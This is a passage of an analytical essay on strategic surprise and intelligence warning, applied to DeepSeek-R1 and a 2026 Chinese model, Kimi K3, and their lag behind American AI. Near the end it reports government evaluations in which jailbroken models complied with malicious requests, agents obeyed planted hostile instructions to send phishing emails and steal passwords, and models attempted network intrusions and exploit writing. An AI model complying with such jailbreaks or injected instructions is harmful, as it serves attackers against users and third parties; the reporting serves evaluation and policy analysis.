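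Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations according to FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the task and the people.

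Some inquiries can still be useful despite an average shift of about 11 points. Some of the change may be reasonable, because an outcome can teach us something about the forces that produced it. But critics who feel sure they would have noticed the crucial report should doubt that feeling. According to Fischhoff's review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it.

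### Grading the parts of a warning

Ikani objects that "success" and "failure" are too crude to describe a process with several stages. Ikani's typology grades three stages separately: how accurately and promptly analysts understood the threat, how well the warning reached the people who could act, and how seriously those people took it. Each stage gets one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. Ikani applied the typology to three crises, using 23 public records.

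| Crisis | Analysis | Delivery | Leaders' reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, as seen by the EU | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Better analysis would not have helped in the American case, because the analysts already had the right answer. The failure was in the response, which a single verdict on the case would hide. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and told the Americans in 2015 that the group was inside the Democratic Party's computers. An FBI agent called the party's national committee and was transferred to the help desk. The employee he eventually reached doubted that he was from the FBI.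 The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published some 20,000 of its emails.

British analysts had foreseen a pandemic, but planners prepared for the wrong kind. A 2018 risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the maximum impact score of 5 and newly identified infectious diseases a 3. Planners assumed the disease would behave like influenza, for which antiviral drugs already existed.

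Ikani also distinguishes successful warning from successful prevention. American intelligence agencies predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in detail, and the Biden administration accepted the prediction, so the warning succeeded even though Russia invaded. The French and German governments were not convinced, partly because their officials remembered the American intelligence error over Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

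The typology is more useful than a simple verdict for deciding what to change, because hiring more analysts will not fix a badly handled phone call. It does not remove hindsight bias, since whoever assigns the grades already knows the outcome. Ikani's three cases are all crises that happened, so they cannot show how often the same faults occur without causing harm.

### Surprises outside the field of view

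A fundamental surprise may come with no warning to assess. One of Bar's examples is the atomic bomb. Japan's leaders knew about the science behind it in 1945, but they considered a bomb infeasible and did not expect the Americans to build and use one. The boundary with ordinary surprise is blurred, since Japan had thought about the bomb and ruled it out, much as Israel ruled out an Egyptian attack. The difference is in how firmly each did so, and in how little a government tries to learn about something it thinks impossible.

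Bar blames this partly on the "streetlight effect". Agencies ask for information about the threats they already know, and the reports they receive confirm that those are the threats that matter.

Bar is more original on what happens after a surprise. Israel recovered quickly in 1973 because it had studied the Egyptian and Syrian armies for years. After a fundamental surprise, an agency may lack people who speak the enemy's language or understand how its leaders think, and extra money speeds recovery only a little. The pattern is less neat than Bar suggests. He does not class Pearl Harbor as a fundamental surprise, yet he reports that the United States had too few Japanese linguists and worsened the shortage by distrusting Americans of Japanese origin.

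Bar recommends choosing some improbable but very harmful scenarios, working out what signs would appear first, and watching for them. He concedes that many of the scenarios will never happen. Betts's trade-off also applies, because a longer watchlist produces more false alarms and leaves analysts less time for each scenario. Keeping a few experts on neglected subjects avoids part of this problem, since they can help a government recover from a surprise even if they didn't predict it.

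### Which findings carry over to technology

Most of this research concerns an enemy who decides to attack, sets a date and gives orders. A spy can learn that date by stealing the war plan, but a technological breakthrough often has no date set in advance. The precise intelligence Dahl emphasizes is therefore useful mainly for single events, such as a weapons test or a launch, and it may come too late to matter, as it would have before Sputnik. For technology, strategic warning is usually worth more than tactical warning, the reverse of what Dahl found for attacks.

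The paradox of the successful warning matters less for forecasts about technology than for warnings of attack. An enemy may cancel an attack when the victim mobilises, but a developer rarely drops a promising line of research because a foreign agency has predicted that it will succeed. Forecasts about technology are therefore easier to score, and analysts can learn which methods work. But if a forecast leads a government to restrict exports of something the developer needs, and progress then slows, an accurate forecast may look alarmist.

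Wirtz's theory applies only partly to an AI breakthrough, because an AI system works whether or not anyone expected it, unlike a surprise attack, which needs an unprepared victim. But a weaker competitor still has more reason to try an unorthodox method, and the stronger one is still inclined to dismiss that method.

The largest difference between predicting AI breakthroughs and predicting wars is that more of the evidence about AI is public. Outside experts can read scientific papers and test products, so an agency can share this evidence without exposing a secret source. Public evidence is also noisy, because developers exaggerate and journalists repeat their claims. Announced advances are far more numerous than wars, and many come to nothing, so researchers can get around the selection problem by checking whether a sign appears more often before real breakthroughs than before disappointments.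 This does not help with secret projects, and the largest breakthroughs are too rare for reliable statistics.

Ambiguity and unreceptive leaders are no less of a problem in technology than in war. Hindsight bias should also apply, since two of the four passages Fischhoff used to study it were about psychotherapy patients. After a breakthrough, the one paper that foreshadowed it will stand out from the thousands that led nowhere, so forecasts dated before it are again better evidence than memory.

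## Was DeepSeek-R1 a strategic surprise?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, an AI model that anyone could download. It roughly matched o1, which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had first previewed in September 2024. A week after R1's release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a single day. Langan Riekhof and Lin present R1 as an instructive case of strategic technological surprise. The model shook an assumption behind American policy and surprised at least some officials. But the government responded modestly, and DeepSeek had hidden very little of its work.

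### What was public before the release

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Outsiders could follow much of its progress:

- **2021.** High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an analysis from Stanford University.
- **2023.** Liang founded DeepSeek. Chinese journalists wrote admiring profiles that described its ambition to build AI as capable as people, as an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, later pointed out.
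- **2 November 2023.** DeepSeek released its first coding model.
- **7 May 2024.** DeepSeek released V2, a general-purpose model so cheap to use that it started a price war among Chinese developers. In a ranking calculated later, Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* places it fifth of the 54 models tracked up to that date. Six days after the release, Jack Clark (2024), in *Import AI 372*, the newsletter of a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, predicted that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models".
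- **June 2024.** A Bloomberg columnist wrote that DeepSeek's new coding model had impressed much of the technical world despite American limits on chips, as Institutional Investor recalled after R1 came out.
- **July 2024.** Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr that China's AI would not remain a follower forever.
- **November 2024.** DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview. On 27 November, in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, analysts translated Liang's July interview and credited the company with "a series of impressive technical breakthroughs".
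- **December 2024.** DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it made R1, with a technical report on how it had trained V3 and what the training had cost.

A list like this makes the signals look clearer than they were, because it leaves out the many other Chinese companies that were releasing models at the time. Some of the signals were also weak. On one mathematics test that Clark cited, V2 scored 43.6%, only slightly above the 42.2% scored by a model from Meta. The November preview was much stronger evidence, because it showed that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model only two months after OpenAI had shown its first. Clark and the ChinaTalk analysts also wrote before R1 appeared, so hindsight cannot have shaped their judgements.

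### The market fall

Most people outside the field noticed DeepSeek late. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, ran three pieces on the company in the eight weeks before R1's release and three more between 25 and 28 January. On 26 January the technology investor Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% the next day. American technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% on 28 January, recovering a little under half of their loss.

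R1 did not change between 20 and 27 January, and investors could have read DeepSeek's cost figure in December, but by 27 January ordinary people were using the model. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report, attributes the sell-off to DeepSeek's free chatbot app, which topped Apple's download chart in the United States and 51 other countries. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published two days after the fall, Dario Amodei suspected that users were also fascinated to see the model's reasoning, because o1 had shown them only its final answers. The date of the crash is therefore poor evidence of when DeepSeek caught up, though it does indicate when investors noticed the company.

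### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in two main stages. In the first, the model that became V3 learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and the training strengthened whatever reasoning led to correct answers. OpenAI had made o1 in much the same way. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers R1 essentially a replication of o1 and much less interesting as engineering than V3.

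V3 was cheap to train because DeepSeek had made several parts of the process more efficient. Its engineers divided the model into many "experts" and used only a few of them for each piece of text, so most of its 671 billion parameters were unused at any moment. They compressed the intermediate results that a model stores about the text it has already processed. They also did many calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

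DeepSeek's chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. Their main handicap was that they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum explains that DeepSeek worked around this bottleneck by programming the hardware at a very low level.

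### What the $6 million paid for

The figure of less than $6 million that news reports often gave as the cost of building R1 was for V3, and came from the V3 report. According to Mok, V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used, that run would take about 57 days of continuous running.

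The company stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, data centres, chip purchases and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, although Amodei thinks this training was probably very cheap. *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French think tank Ifri, cites a specialist firm's much higher estimate of the company's total investment.

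| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip time for V3's final training run | DeepSeek, cited by Mok |
| A few tens of millions | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 | Amodei |
| About $1 billion | The 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned | Amodei |
| $1.6 billion | DeepSeek's total investment, if it had 10,000 H100s | Pajot |

The first two rows are roughly comparable and suggest that a leading American model cost several times as much to train as V3. Many commentators instead compared the first row with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient.

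Nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many chips it had. Chinese observers quoted by ChinaTalk thought it had 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Amodei relied on reports of 50,000 chips of three types and thought that the big American developers had only two or three times as many. If the figure of 50,000 is right, V3's final training run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips.

It was also unclear whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. OpenAI said it was looking into this, and Amodei took no position. If DeepSeek had done so, its achievement depended partly on its rivals' work. That would not have reassured U.S. officials, because it would mean American companies were helping competitors catch up whenever they sold access to their best models.

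### Who was surprised

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since November 2023, when the company released its first coding model. This makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek was unknown to US officials, but they could have watched it for a year without expecting it to match OpenAI. Buchanan was also speaking after R1's release, so a written forecast from 2024, like the CIA's forecasts of a Soviet satellite, would be better evidence of what the White House expected.

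At a conference in June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said her team had met senior officials, including some from the National Security Council, before the company released its first reasoning model (The Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Mulligan said OpenAI "didn't expect" the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

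OpenAI was therefore right about when a competitor would catch up but wrong about which one. Officials who heard "competition" may well have thought of Google or Anthropic and assumed China was further behind. The November 2024 preview should have corrected that assumption two months before R1 came out. Mulligan's account is second-hand evidence of what officials believed, and it comes from a company that benefits when Washington worries about Chinese AI.

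In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), the political scientist Amy Zegart said that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of the AI professors she met at Stanford a couple of weeks later, who had followed the company for about two years. Langan Riekhof and Lin's broader claim about AI researchers also relies on a discussion among Stanford faculty, so both accounts may draw on many of the same people. The Cipher Brief reports that many leading American AI developers said they were surprised, and Mulligan called the moment "jarring" for OpenAI and its competitors. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek did not surprise researchers who had read its papers, but many capable people in the industry had not read them.

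There is little evidence on whether R1 surprised the intelligence services. Zegart did not explain how she knew that the CIA was surprised, and the agency's assessments are secret. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. But The Cipher Brief reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. The timing may have added to the surprise, because R1 appeared on the day of President Trump's inauguration, when a new team replaced the White House staff who had been watching DeepSeek.

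Congress first reacted with uncertainty. Nine days after DeepSeek made R1 available for anyone to test, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (Bloomberg Government, *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, 2025).

### Was it a failure of imagination?

Langan Riekhof and Lin think DeepSeek-R1 was a strategic surprise. In their view, people who study China did not consider that Chinese engineers might make up for weaker chips by tailoring their software to them. Programmers had known the technique for decades, but most had neglected it because each new generation of chips was so much faster than the last. Observers who assumed that better performance always required better hardware therefore underestimated what DeepSeek could do.

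Amodei rejects part of this account, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors and that export controls were not the main reason for its inventiveness. However, Liang had called access to chips the company's biggest problem, and Mok reports that DeepSeek acknowledged having about a quarter of its competitors' computing power. These claims may be compatible, since DeepSeek could have had plenty of chips for one training run of V3's size but too few for experiments and larger models.

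"Failure of imagination" is also too strong, because some people had considered the possibility. The Bloomberg columnist described it in June 2024, seven months before R1. The mistake looks more like Israel's conception of 1973. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the political scientist Yasir Atalan describes the conventional wisdom in Washington that American companies had a decisive lead because they could afford huge amounts of computing power, and that export controls would protect that lead. Just as Sadat found a war plan that did not need long-range bombers, DeepSeek built a model close to the frontier without the chips that Americans thought it needed.

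But R1 showed only what a good Chinese team could do under the first, looser version of the export controls. China could buy H800s legally until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and RUSI notes that DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before then. A model trained mainly on chips available after October 2023 would be a better test of the later rules, but no such model could have existed for long by January 2025.

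### Was R1 on the expected trend?

Amodei argues that nobody should have been astonished by V3's cost, because training had been getting cheaper for years. He estimates that better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability to about a quarter each year. By early 2025, a developer should therefore have been able to match the leading American models of about a year before for a quarter of what they had cost. Amodei thinks V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by enough to halve the expected cost again. A model on the trend would then have cost an eighth as much as its American counterpart:

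expected cost = cost of the American model ÷ (4 × 2)

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend only if the comparable American model cost more than that. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", which would put V3 close to the trend.

The result depends heavily on the factor of four, which Amodei calls a guess. In 2020 his team published a lower figure of 1.68 a year. At that rate, and with the same allowance for quality, V3 would have beaten the trend if the American model cost more than about $19 million, which it apparently did. The older figure is probably too low, since it left out better hardware and Amodei thinks progress has sped up. Still, V3's place on the trend is less certain than his essay suggests. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter chip controls.

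Even if Amodei is right, an event can follow a trend and still surprise a government. The trend implied that somebody would soon train a good model for a few million dollars, but not that the first company to do so would be Chinese. Amodei calls that unprecedented and "geopolitically significant". OpenAI's forecast had also been wrong on this point.

### Did markets and the press overreact?

Investors had two reasons to sell. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if developers needed fewer to train good models, and American AI companies now had a cheaper competitor. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because developers usually spend any savings on training better models. Mok and Pajot both mention the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it. This was a good reason to doubt that the panic was justified, but the paradox holds only when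 demand for what the resource produces grows by more than efficiency does.

Pajot goes further and accuses American companies and officials of "feigned surprise", arguing that Washington regularly singles out a foreign adversary to spur its own technology sector. He points out that American researchers soon built an open reasoning model for less than $50 and got almost no attention, which he takes as evidence that people cared mainly about DeepSeek's nationality. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, because the $50 paid only for the final round of training on a model that another company had already built. Some people had reasons to exaggerate their alarm, but Mulligan's story was mildly embarrassing for OpenAI, so she is less likely to have invented the surprise.

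The reaction also included much unfounded disbelief. One widely shared post, which Hetzner quotes, called DeepSeek a "state psyop" that was faking its low costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more measured, calling the model impressive for its price and promising that his company would "obviously deliver much better models", according to Fortune (2025).

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik was popular, but most specialists who examined it disagreed. Atalan objected that DeepSeek still depended on American hardware and that AI companies continually overtake one another, whereas the first satellite launch could happen only once. According to RUSI, a real Sputnik moment would require China to surpass the United States. This might happen if Chinese industry put AI to better use, or if Chinese scientists succeeded with a kind of AI that American companies had neglected.

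The comparison with Sputnik fits the reaction better than the technology. In 1957, as in 2025, some officials had been watching the rival's programme while the public had not, and the event changed beliefs about the rival's power more than it changed that power. But the Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek was months behind OpenAI. Americans in 1957 also had to guess how good the Soviet rocket was. Anyone with enough computing power could download R1 and test it, which is partly why sober assessments appeared within a week.

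### The five questions applied

The first two questions, on expectations and signals, have fairly clear answers. Some decision makers did expect otherwise, according to both Mulligan and themselves. There were public signals, and the best one, the reasoning preview, came two months before the release.

The most detailed evidence on the third question, whether the balance of power changed, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI. CAISI tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models against four American models on 19 benchmarks, and published the results on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved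 over 20% more tasks. One of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use on average. This does not contradict DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 cheaply, because CAISI measured what users pay, not what developers spend on training.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse. When testers used a common technique for getting round safety rules, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted by a third party. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often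 as the American models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", a political summary of gaps that varied from task to task. The tests took place months after R1's release, and by then American companies had brought out much stronger models. The results therefore don't measure how close DeepSeek was in January, though they do show that matching o1 did not give it lasting parity. Kimi K3, which another Chinese company released in July 2026, gives more recent evidence of how far China lags.

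R1 had a larger effect on the adoption of Chinese AI. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, despite the security problems. In the Hoover interview, Zegart argued that R1 had revealed a race between countries to get the world to adopt their AI, and that adoption matters more than inventing the best model. If Zegart is right, the main surprise was the spread of Chinese AI. But downloads are a rough measure of influence, because a developer can try a model once and never use it again.

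The fourth question is whether the event required a major response, and Washington's recorded response was modest. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" but also "very much a positive development", because it might let companies get the same results for less money. The White House had announced the $500 billion Stargate project to build American data centres the week before the market fall, so the project was not a response to it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, but Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the fall. House administrators barred DeepSeek from official use while they reviewed it. In August 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to investigate the data security of Chinese models, according to MeriTalk.

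The most consequential decisions concerned export controls. Amodei wanted to ban the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, on the grounds that cheaper training made every chip more valuable. Atalan wanted narrower controls, arguing that broad ones pushed other countries to innovate on their own or turn to China. The administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. Nothing in this record resembles the new agencies and education spending that followed Sputnik.

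Langan Riekhof and Lin say a strategic surprise must warrant a major response, and they do not identify one that DeepSeek warranted. R1 gave officials good reason to follow Chinese laboratories more closely and to reconsider how long the controls would preserve an American lead, but it did not create an emergency. By a strict definition, it was therefore not a strategic surprise, and Zegart's own description of it as a "near miss" fits better.

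DeepSeek probably did not intend to catch Washington off guard, since it published its methods and put a preview of R1 online two months before the release. Langan Riekhof and Lin nevertheless list China, through DeepSeek, among the perpetrators of strategic surprise, most of whom they believe meant to surprise a rival. Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated R1 with the models that three other laboratories announced before the Lunar New Year, but he offered little evidence beyond the timing, and companies have ordinary reasons to finish work before a long holiday. Mok doubts that the state planned DeepSeek's rise, and Pajot suggests that its success may have been a pleasant surprise for Beijing too.

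## What did Kimi K3 show about estimates of China's lag?

In spring 2026, estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones ranged from almost nothing to about eight months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found that the Chinese lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Stanford University's AI Index reported near parity on one leaderboard. On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and within days commentators declared that the American lead was over.

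### How test scores become months

To measure a lag, testers give a Chinese model a set of benchmarks (standard collections of tasks) and look up when the leading American model was equally good. CAISI used a method from exam marking called Item Response Theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

P(solved) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

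CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 200 points of ability triples its odds. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On any given task, Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4 Pro's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 had about twelve times. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

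DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The two estimates differed mainly because of the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built but had not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can train their models for public tests, so private ones are usually better evidence. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so it is less likely to have made a mistake in running the model.

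### Why Epoch AI gets both four months and seven

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found, the best open-weight models averaged 8 points below the frontier. The frontier itself has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The lag ought to be:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch nevertheless reported four months, mainly because of how it handles ties. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag grew to six months. The remaining month probably arises because the frontier advances in steps, when companies release models,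 rather than along a straight line.

The four-month figure is best read as the shortest lag the data can support. It is useful to a government worried about surprise, but the stricter figure is a better guide to the likely lag.

Epoch's estimate of an average lag of seven months for China used a different rule, which treated scores within one point of each other as equal, and data that ended in December 2025. Its agreement with the calculation above is therefore partly coincidence, although the two studies cover many of the same models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

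The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops at once. By the stricter rule, in scores Epoch published in September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was 5.2 months behind when it came out on 19 May. It was still the best Chinese model on 15 July, and by then the lag had grown to 7.1 months. K3 cut it to 4.4 months the next day, but part of that apparent leap only reversed the growth in the lag since May.

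The gap in ability can also widen while the lag shrinks. Before models learned to reason at length, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounted to 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag amounts to 4.7 points. The AI commentator thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now".

### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimated that design changes and better training had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into ability. Moonshot first offered K3 as an online service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, lists that date for their release.

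Moonshot, K3's developer, wrote that the model "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and admitted to a noticeable gap in user experience. Many people who announced that China had caught up claimed more for K3 than Moonshot did.

The company published results on 35 benchmarks. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39% and Fable 5 at 35%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5%, behind Fable 5 at 53.3%. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), counted K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. When Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, its own hard mathematics benchmark, K3 scored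 below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

K3 did best where users judged the results by eye. Developers who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost per task at $0.95, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.06 and far below Fable 5's $2.75. K3 still cost more than earlier Chinese models.

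Estimates of K3's lag varied as widely as the results:

| Basis of the estimate | K3's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| General judgement | At least 4 months, probably about 6 | thezvi |

The first two rows differ because the indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a guide to everyday usefulness. Epoch's index covers a wider range of abilities and adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty.

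Even on a single index, a small change in score can change the estimated lag substantially. Epoch AI gives K3 a score of 157.33, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55, released on 5 March). Under the rule that scores within one point are equal, K3 was 4.4 months behind. Another 0.22 points would have tied it with GPT-5.4 Pro and cut the lag to 2.8 months. The likely range for K3's score spans about 5 points, so a reported six-week fall in China's lag may reflect only uncertainty in the score.

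### How markets and Washington reacted

*A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reported that K3 had taken the American technology industry by surprise. The day after K3's release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

In Hong Kong, shares in two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors had fallen by midday, Zhipu's by 21.9% and MiniMax's by 13.8%, according to Reuters figures repeated by AskFuzz. After R1, the best-known loser had been Nvidia, an American company. The falls in Hong Kong suggest that investors saw K3 partly as a threat to other Chinese companies' business, and competition among Chinese companies has little to do with the balance between states.

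Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the result "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race. Sacks was already arguing for light regulation, and K3 gave him a new example, but a weak one, because a Chinese success does not show that American rules had slowed anyone down. By 23 July the Trump administration was making new threats amid accusations that Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

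### Had China caught up?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". As quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, or about five to seven weeks, supports his estimate.

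In government tests of hacking ability, however, K3 was well behind the best American models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models.

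The other test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Models had to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models wrote this kind of exploit for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

These results count heavily against the claim that China had caught up, because hacking matters more to state power than website design does. But they are preliminary. The 41 flaws were all in one piece of software, the simulated network had no defenders, and the testers could run only some of their usual tests on K3. A zero on a hard test can also make a model look further behind than it is. K3 got part of the way on many of the flaws, and its overall score on that test was 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight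 model for hacking.

K3 may matter more for security than its ranking suggests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. Moonshot also cannot withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

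### How much did distillation contribute?

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling its models by training on millions of exchanges with them. This affects how to interpret the lag, because if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, and cutting off their access should widen the gap. Neither conclusion holds if they depend on their own research.

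Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, said distillation could not explain how good K3 was. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has blamed distillation for China's progress. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote that K3 "proves that Chinese AI capabilities are real", according to Flanders-China. But thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled", and scaling01 thought distillation accounted for at least some of the recent Chinese gains but could not tell how much.

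These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can distil a rival's models and also do good research. The strongest form of the accusation is less plausible because Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, which left Moonshot little time to collect its answers and train on them. Moonshot would have had longer to learn from older models such as Opus 4.6. K3 also beat every American model in Moonshot's comparison on a few tests, which would be hard to achieve by copying alone. Distillation probably shortened the lag, but no public evidence shows by how much.

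### Had "six to twelve months" become a conception?

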